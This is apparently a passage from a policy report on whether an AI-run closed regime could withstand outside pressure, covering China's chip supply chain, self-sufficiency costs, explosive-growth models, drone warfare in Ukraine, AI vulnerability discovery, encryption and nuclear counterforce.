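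## Whether AI can replace foreign inputs and markets, 2018 to 2026

A regime that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI would need a steady supply of advanced chips, which no country makes entirely on its own. China provides the best evidence on whether a large state could learn to do so, because the United States has spent years cutting off its supplies.

In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in a dispute over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks and resumed them only after President Trump agreed to a settlement. The United States restricted sales to Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, in 2019, and to the whole Chinese chip industry in 2022. In December 2024 it also restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

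### From quartz to finished chip

*Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) describes a supply chain that runs through at least eleven economies. One or two countries dominate most of the difficult steps.

| Step | What it involves | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers use specialised software to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing | American chip designers such as Nvidia; two American firms and a German-owned one sell most of the software |
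| Materials | Refiners turn quartz into pure silicon, which other firms slice into wafers | Germany and the United States for pure quartz, Japan for many of the chemicals |
| Lithography | Machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers | ASML, a Dutch company |
| Fabrication | Factories build up the chip layer by layer | TSMC in Taiwan, then Samsung in South Korea |
| Memory | Separate chips store data and feed it to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States |
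| Packaging | Factories join processors to memory and test them | TSMC for the best AI chips; China and South-East Asia for many others |

Lithography is among the hardest steps to copy. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, called immersion machines, use a film of water to print sharper patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which prints much finer patterns. Only ASML sells them, and export controls stop it from selling them to China. A chipmaker without EUV can print each layer in several DUV passes, but every pass takes time and may be slightly misaligned.

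ASML also depends on a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss, for some of its mirrors. If one of these mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

### What China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, to produce them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Together, the 2026 chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei is producing less than 4% as much computing power.

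Part of Huawei's output still depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked to move data quickly.

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore use foreign memory. Chinese firms bought more than ten million HBM stacks before the 2024 controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Earlier Ascend chips depended even more on foreign parts. Huawei had got round the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

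SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is also lower. If flaws are scattered randomly, the yield is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of flaws per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. With *D* at 0.2, about 26% of the 6.65-square-centimetre dies for Huawei's 2025 chip would work. Huawei shrank the dies to about 4 square centimetres for its 2026 chip, which would raise the yield to 45% but leaves less room for transistors. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

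Memory now limits production more than factory capacity does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI thinks its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory would be much more plentiful by then, but Nvidia's chips would be even further ahead.

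Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. That may slightly overstate the lag, since Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months. But Huawei also admitted that it could not meet demand.

China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines, according to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The manufacturer, a little-known state company in Shanghai, reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. JP Morgan analysts warned that a handful of machines does not prove reliable mass production. China also has an EUV prototype, which engineers finished in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a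 working chip, according to TrendForce (2025). The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China has been much more successful with older types of chip. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that Chinese factories can make these chips profitably and at full capacity, mostly by selling to Chinese customers. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion at SMIC, 90.8% of it from China. American controls have helped by keeping foreign competitors out, much as a tariff would.

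The Chinese government's plan for 2026–2030 gives top priority to breakthroughs at every stage of chipmaking, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). But *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast that China will meet only 66% of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035.

### Why Chinese models are closer to the frontier

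China lags by months in AI models and by years in chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). These results can all be right, because a small difference in test scores may take months to close.

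Software is easier to copy than a factory. Developers can study published methods, train a model on a rival model's answers, or download a model. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best freely downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

But Chinese developers still depend partly on foreign chips, despite the small gap in models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese companies also have less computing power to run their models for millions of users or robots. China can make up for some of this by linking thousands of weaker chips and using more electricity. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

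### Rare earths and leverage in return

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers use in magnets for motors, missiles and robots. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven of them, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop work. It announced much broader controls that October. Three weeks later the two countries agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have restricted sales to thousands more Chinese-owned companies.

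This suggests that a regime can also resist an embargo by controlling something its rivals need. Iran used the Strait of Hormuz similarly, though with far greater losses. But such leverage requires trade, because a regime that became fully self-sufficient and stopped exporting would have nothing left to withhold, and its rivals would build their own refineries.

### Why scale matters

Even a country that knew how to make everything would pay more if it produced only for itself. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a plant reaches its lowest cost per unit. It is very large in chipmaking, because a modern factory costs tens of billions of dollars and its owner must also develop a production process.

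Suppose a factory that serves the world market makes 600,000 wafers a year, costs $18 billion and lasts five years. Developing the process costs another $1.2 billion a year. A closed country needs only 150,000 wafers a year. A common engineering rule is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a factory a quarter of the size costs about 44% as much, but developing the process costs the same.

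| Cost per wafer | World market | One closed country |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and equipment | $6,000 | $10,450 |
| Developing the process | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Running costs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $13,000 | $23,450 |

The closed country pays 80% more per wafer than the world market price. If AI cut the cost of developing a process by 90% everywhere, a wafer would cost about $16,250 in the closed country and $11,200 on the world market. The country would still pay 45% more, because its smaller factories would still cost more per wafer.

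A closed country would face the same problem with every machine and chemical the factory used. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and an American industry association estimated that fully local supply chains in each major region would require at least $1 trillion of investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. Those figures predate the AI boom and most of the American controls, so they are a poor guide to today's costs.

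Scale is a smaller problem for China than it would be for a country the size of North Korea, because China's home market can support several large chip factories. It could still be a problem for EUV machines, since ASML sells only a few dozen a year worldwide.

### Which costs AI could cut

As in Russia's aircraft programme, AI could speed up design more than building and testing. The table also covers the other costs of self-sufficiency.

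| Cost of self-sufficiency | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Write chip software and search for better layouts | Producing the design and correcting faults |
| Engineering labour | Run experiments and adjust machines around the clock | Robots and instruments for the physical work |
| Know-how | Reconstruct methods from manuals, sensors and dismantled machines | Details that engineers learn only by making thousands of wafers |
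| Ores | Find deposits and suggest substitutes | Metals the country does not have |
| Energy | Reduce waste and design power plants | Building the plants and finding fuel |
| Market size | Lower the fixed cost of each new product | Large factories and specialised machines |
| Time | Plan construction and simulate some tests | Building work, and tests of how long parts last |

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, estimates that bringing a chip factory into service takes 2.5 to 6.5 years.

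### How one country might outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the economics of AI, thinks these limits could be temporary. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out his argument. An economy of self-copying machines may grow faster as it gets larger, and one equation with this property is:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's initial size, and its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current size. Suppose one group of countries has 60% of world output and starts growing at 5% a year, while the rest have 40% and start at 3.3%. The first group's economy is 1.5 times as large as the other at the start, three times as large after 15 years and 11 times as large after 19. In year 20 the equation gives infinite output for the first group, so it can describe only the period before physical limits constrain growth.

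Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other three quarters traded freely among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter now, but could reach 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

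Davidson accepts that no country is self-sufficient but expects the damage from cutting off trade to be brief. In one example, a sudden break reduces every country's output to a third. Recovery would take about 37 years at 3% annual growth, but about 19 months if output doubled every year. A country could also reduce its trade gradually without its output ever falling.

The argument supports immunity only for a regime that leads in AI or belongs to the larger bloc. It implies that other countries will outgrow a closed regime with 10% of world output. Davidson suggests that the United States and its allies could outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their chip controls.

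Copying could save a regime that lags, and Davidson considers this the best objection to the whole argument. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can steal, buy or reverse-engineer it. China's AI models support the objection, but its EUV prototype suggests that copying can be slow. Engineers with access to ASML parts still had no working chips months after finishing the prototype.

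Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an automated industry could copy itself, using 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Production would double roughly every year if robots replaced human workers and nearly all output went into new machines and factories. If half the output went to people instead, production would double every 20 months.

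Foreign markets would matter less to such an economy because its own factories would buy most of its output. Growth would also eventually solve the problem of scale. A country with 2% of world output would match the size of today's world economy after fewer than six doublings. It could then support many plants that are too large for it now, though the most efficient plants might also have become larger.

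### Bottlenecks and the first generation of machines

Economists who study bottlenecks ask what happens to growth when an essential input does not expand. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it.

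In Restrepo's model, AGI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, and long-run output becomes:

Y = A(Q + H) + N

Q is the country's computing power, and H is the human skill that competes with AI, measured in the same units. A converts both into output, and N is the limited contribution of work that only people still do. H and N stay roughly fixed while Q grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Growth is steady rather than explosive, even when AI also does the scientific research.

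In this model, chips matter more to an isolated regime. If the regime's computing power grew by only 10% a year, its output would eventually grow at the same rate, however good its AI software was. Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing, which chip controls try to prevent.

Binder replies that a few tasks that machines cannot do would not stop growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good answer when the missing input is labour, but a poor one when it is a rare metal or an EUV machine, because displaced workers cannot supply either. Even 402 industries are too few to show whether a country can make every specialised part.

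The first generation of machines is the hardest to build. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double at first, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity supply would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Most countries would have to import many of the first robots, tools and chips. China has a better start than most, since it installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

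A stockpile of imported chips can cover the early years, but fast growth soon uses it up. Suppose a regime has 10,000 robots and enough imported chips for a million. If the number of robots doubles every year, the chips run out in less than seven years. Ten times as many chips would last only about three years longer. To keep growing, the regime would have to start making its own chips before the stockpile ran out.

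Oil is also likely to run short, and Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy is several times larger. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so more expensive ore would not slow growth much, as long as the country had the ore or could buy it.

### What falling behind would mean

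The same lag matters more when growth is faster, as the comparison with nineteenth-century Japan showed. The table shows how many times larger a leading economy is than one that follows the same path after a delay.

| Growth per year | 7 months behind | 2 years behind | 4 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.69 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 4 | 16 |

The gap also widens if the regime's economy grows more slowly than its rivals' economies. If the regime's economy grows at 3% a year and its rivals' at 10%, the ratio of their economies' size to its own increases 3.7-fold in 20 years. If the rivals' economies grow at 30%, the ratio increases about 105-fold. A regime could become steadily richer and still have an economy too small to match its rivals' weapons.

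Sytsma simulated a leading and a following economy thousands of times to test whether such gaps would close. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of the runs. The leader became 100 times richer within 20 years in 39–62% of the runs, depending on how long its head start lasted and how quickly investment adjusted. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of those cases.

These percentages are useful for comparing mechanisms but are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew each unknown at random from a wide range. The range for AI progress made it self-reinforcing in about 62% of the runs. Sytsma also tested the effect of the follower restricting the leader's access to chips and other supplies once the leader was five times richer. Moderate restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it. A regime that hoped to use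 rare earths in this way would therefore have to act early.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht describes what life might be like in a country that chose self-sufficiency and fell behind. Leicht writes mainly about middle powers, such as those in Europe, that depend on American AI and could lose access to it. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to cut off Claude Fable 5, then a leading model, until 1 July. A country that responded by protecting its own AI companies would give its other firms worse tools, and would then have to protect those firms too. Leicht thinks such a country might be stable at home, with living standards still rising, but would have less and less to offer its trading partners.

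South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed abroad successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A closed regime whose rivals grew faster would find reopening harder each year. An autocracy might accept this more readily than a democracy, as North Korea has.

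## Automated defence and cyber security, 2022 to 2026

A regime that fell behind its rivals could still be safe if territory and computer networks became much easier to defend than to attack. Premise 5 of the argument for immunity assumes something like this for attacks too small or too well hidden to draw a nuclear response. The best evidence about land and air comes from the war in Ukraine, and about networks from the race to find and repair software flaws in 2026.

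### Attacking across watched ground

Small drones carrying explosives cause around 80% of all casualties in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news site. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). That total is probably too high, because at the same pace drones would account for about 94% of the 390,000 Russian losses that Euromaidan Press projects for the whole year.

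On the ground, drones favour the defender because an attacker has to move. Drones monitor almost every road and field within 15–20 kilometres of the front, so vehicles that gather for an assault come under attack before it begins, while defenders can stay in dugouts and cellars. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war in Ukraine, calls large-scale manoeuvre "extremely difficult, but not impossible". Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers who reach some parts of the front survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*.

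Attackers can adapt, however. In 2025 Russia sent its soldiers forward in very small groups and took 31–34% more territory than in 2024, while its losses fell slightly, from 430,000 to 418,000. It therefore lost about a quarter fewer men per square kilometre gained. But the year's gains were less than 1% of Ukraine's territory, and in 2026 the advance largely stalled as Ukraine learned to stop these groups.

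Autonomy has made drones harder to stop. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones now steer themselves over the last few hundred metres once the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that self-steering raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

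The war in Ukraine is an incomplete test of automated defence, because neither side controls the air. A defender that lost its air defences, as Iran did in 2025, would struggle to protect its drone factories. An attacker might also accept heavier losses if robots did most of the fighting, since an advance would then cost mainly money.

### Long-range strikes and interceptor drones

The same technology makes areas far from the front less safe. Defenders cannot hide or move a refinery, power station or data centre, and the attacker chooses when to strike. Russia has used drones against Ukrainian supply routes and other targets up to 100–120 kilometres behind the front, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* describes Russia's longer-range strikes as intended to wear down Ukraine's ability to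 fight, repair and govern.

Only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets in Russia, according to research by RUSI, a British defence institute, cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Hitting a heavily defended target can take more than 100 drones. But if each drone cost $50,000, the 100 needed for ten hits at that rate would cost $5 million, far less than a new refinery. Justin Bronk, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026), says the strikes have also forced Russia to move air defences away from the front, which makes targets there easier to hit.

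Distance and border controls are not complete protection. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from lorries that its agents had parked nearby. One of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

Air defences also improve. One type of guided rocket hit its target nearly 70% of the time in 2022, but often only about 8% of the time in 2025. Cost is a harder problem for the defender. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, while the long-range drones that Russia launches by the hundred cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Ukraine therefore builds interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy larger ones, for a few thousand dollars each.

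Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80% of these but that the remaining 20% was still a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Raising the rate to 90% would halve the number of hits, but Russia could undo the improvement by launching twice as many drones. The side with more factories therefore has a large advantage in a long war.

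### Imported parts

Most of the world's small drone motors, batteries and cameras come from China, and the motors need rare-earth magnets. Ukraine and Russia both assemble drones at home but still buy many of these parts from Chinese suppliers. In early 2026, Russia began fitting drones on a large scale with terminals for Starlink, a satellite network owned by the American company SpaceX. In February, SpaceX blocked the terminals Russia was using.

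A regime under embargo could smuggle or stockpile motors and chips more easily than oil, because they are small and cheap. But a modern war uses them up quickly. If an army lost 10,000 drones a day, parts for a million drones would last 100 days. China could make more parts in its own factories, while a smaller closed state would need a friendly supplier.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Most software contains flaws that could let an outsider steal data or take control. AI helps both attackers and defenders find these flaws. An attacker may need only one, while a defender has to find each flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every machine.

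In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to search their own code for flaws. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older model had found in version 148.

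Volunteers who maintain free software have fixed flaws much more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed only 217 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings by early November. Some findings weren't real problems, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

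VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, probably makes the project look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can count only the flaws in free software, not those that companies such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. The 217 also seems to be an undercount, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Attackers had used only two of the 442.

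AI helps defenders most when they can repair nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one of those left. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. If the owner repairs 90 of them, the attacker still has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the other ten. If the owner repairs 99, the chance falls to 30%.

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have pointed to advantages for both attackers and defenders. In September Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argued that attackers can use AI more freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack does them little harm, but a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve it. In its annual report in November, the agency predicted that defenders would keep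 a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but warned that this was "not a given" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

These views are compatible because Chismon described what defenders can do now, while the annual report described what they could do with enough investment. By early November, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

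### Software with a proof

Programmers can avoid some of this contest by proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2009 Australian researchers did this for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The work took about 20 person-years. An American military research programme later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional hackers who already controlled one part of its computer could not break into the rest.

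AI could make such proofs much less work to produce, because it can now write long proofs that a computer checks. But a proof covers only what the specification describes. If the specification leaves out a danger, or the chip doesn't behave as the proof assumes, the program can still be unsafe. It is also much harder to specify what a police robot should do than what an operating system's core should do. A rich state could rebuild its most important systems this way, but it would still have millions of lines of older code.

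### AI discoveries about encryption

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum systems, many based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In late 2026 officials and researchers discussed two AI discoveries, one about the new systems and one about those already in use.

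| | Anthropic's published result | The undisclosed discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Some lattice problems behind the new standards | Some encryption now in use |
| Whether it needs a quantum computer | Yes, an impossibly large one | British officials would not say |
| How serious it is | No practical threat at present | Real, but no "immediate and widespread threat", according to American agencies |

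CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the published attack would take vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks. One panel member said in Shao's *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (2026) that it would need a computer much larger than the observable universe. But the result suggests that making some lattice systems larger would add less protection than researchers had believed, and the panel expects the attack to improve. Other results in the same work strengthened the case for less structured lattices.

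The American standards agency, NIST (2026), said it was still confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. The United States had already moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Officials also stressed that buyers should be able to replace encryption quickly. Some older equipment cannot be updated, and spies are storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later.

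A closed state may have more to fear from the undisclosed discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from the United States through classified channels. A hostile regime would get no such warning and might not know which of its messages foreigners could read. It could deliver secret keys by hand to its most important command posts, but this would be impractical for a whole economy.

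### Disconnecting from the world

A regime can disconnect its networks from the internet to give foreign hackers fewer ways in. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried several years earlier to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with a version of the Stuxnet computer worm, but could not reach the isolated machines. Isolation is not complete protection, though, since Stuxnet had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that was also disconnected from the internet.

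An isolated country also tends to run older software. In January 2022 one American hacker repeatedly took most of North Korea's public websites offline, and told *Wired* that known but unpatched flaws had made this possible. The outages did little harm because hardly any North Koreans can use the internet, but similar outages could do much more harm to an economy run by AI.

The NCSC expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in older technology on a large scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A closed state can copy the patches that foreign companies publish, but attackers can also study those patches to find the flaws they fix. If the state takes months to test and install a patch, it may be more vulnerable during that time than it was before the patch came out.

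Isolation also limits a regime's network defenders, who see fewer foreign attacks, have fewer colleagues to learn from, and cannot easily hire foreign specialists. Downloadable AI models could make up for some of this, though the regime's rivals would usually have better ones.

### When police and soldiers are machines

Automated police would give outsiders a new way to attack a regime, because enemies can hack a government's tools of control and use them against it. In 2021 exiled Belarusian programmers stole police databases that included the names of suspected informers. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to follow Iranian leaders' bodyguards.

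These were thefts of information, and the police still took orders from their own government. If AI also dispatched patrols, decided whom to arrest or controlled drones, an intruder might be able to disable or redirect those systems. Nobody has yet taken over a country's security forces this way, partly because no country has automated them to that extent.

Automated systems can also fail without being attacked. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. A similar fault could disable a regime's automated police for a day, which might give its opponents enough time to overthrow it.

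A regime could keep several independent systems, limit what each one can do and give people the power to switch them off. But those people could use that power during a coup. The more a regime relied on human guards as a backup, the more it would need their loyalty, which automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Rich leaders and lagging closed states

The evidence tends to favour a defender that is rich and leads in AI. Such a state can search its software for flaws before its rivals do, replace old equipment and build its own interceptors. Russia's experience suggests that even a powerful state cannot stop every small attack, so premise 5 is too strong if it means complete protection. But a regime may need only enough protection to keep its army, police and economy working, and one that leads in AI could probably manage that.

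For a lagging closed state, the evidence is mixed on land and mostly unfavourable elsewhere. Cheap drones can help a weaker defender. Ukraine, whose economy is about a tenth the size of Russia's, largely stalled Russia's advance, but it also had foreign money, intelligence and parts.

Even a short lag in AI could endanger a regime's networks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If a regime's AI were that far behind, its rivals would always have tools that could find flaws its own defenders had missed. NCSC officials warned in 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that fall behind. A closed state that fell behind might be very hard to occupy, but could still lose control of its power stations, cameras or drones to foreign hackers.

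## Whether a large AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed state, 2006 to 2026

A regime that fell far enough behind in AI might lose its nuclear deterrent as well as control of its networks. The dispute over whether a state could lose its deterrent is older than today's AI. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

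### Accuracy and sensors

In a 2006 article, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, tested their claim on Russia, the hardest case. Russia had 55% fewer intercontinental missiles, 39% fewer strategic bombers and 80% fewer missile submarines than in 1990, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study offers sobering analysis of U.S. nuclear dominance*. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) explained that they had used the same models that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming attack would fail. With modern forces, the models suggested that it could succeed.

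Better missile guidance was a large part of the reason. Lieber and Press's 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. One warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. At the 2017 rate, two warheads per silo would leave about two intact, if the misses were independent. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful, which reduces fallout and civilian deaths.

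Lieber and Press thought that better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide, and that arms reductions had left fewer targets to destroy. They expected the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

The argument made many people angry. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators quickly dismissed it and began to speculate about why it was published. Blair and Chen (2006) found the suggestion that the United States had deliberately sought this ability especially controversial. Lieber and Press replied that the American government was openly working on neutralising enemy weapons through missile defence, cyberattacks, and conventional and nuclear strikes.

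In an exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected on technical grounds that Lieber and Press had given no valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This is a good argument for the safety of American submarines, but it gives little reassurance to a regime with a few noisy submarines or none.

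Lieber and Press accepted in 2016 that many countries could make their forces much safer, given enough time and motivation. China has since been building up its arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and the American defence department projected at least 1,500 by 2035.

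### Finding submarines, launchers and silos

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to defeat nuclear retaliation: destroying every enemy weapon in what strategists call a splendid first strike, blocking launch orders, and intercepting missiles. They think AI could help with all three but would probably not end nuclear deterrence unless it advanced extremely fast.

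Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mainly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale expects large groups of radar satellites to expose submarines, with help from lasers that can detect them as deep as 200 metres in clear weather.

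A satellite would see a submarine only briefly. Following it would take underwater drones, most of which have little endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. A navy could also confuse the search by playing recordings of a submarine through loudspeakers, or keep its submarines near home, where it can protect them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

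There is some historical evidence for both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press say that at times it followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy thinks the United States still could never have carried out a disarming first strike, because the Soviet Union had many other weapons.

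Mobile launchers are large lorries that carry missiles between hiding places. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's launchers. AI is well suited to this search because it can go through satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts, and governments have paraded many of these vehicles in public.

The attacker must also strike before the launcher has moved far. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 700 square kilometres after 15 minutes, if the terrain allowed it. If AI reduced the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 80 square kilometres, and the attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it. But if the launcher drove twice as fast, the area would be four times as large. Decoys, tunnels and netting over roads would also make the attack harder.

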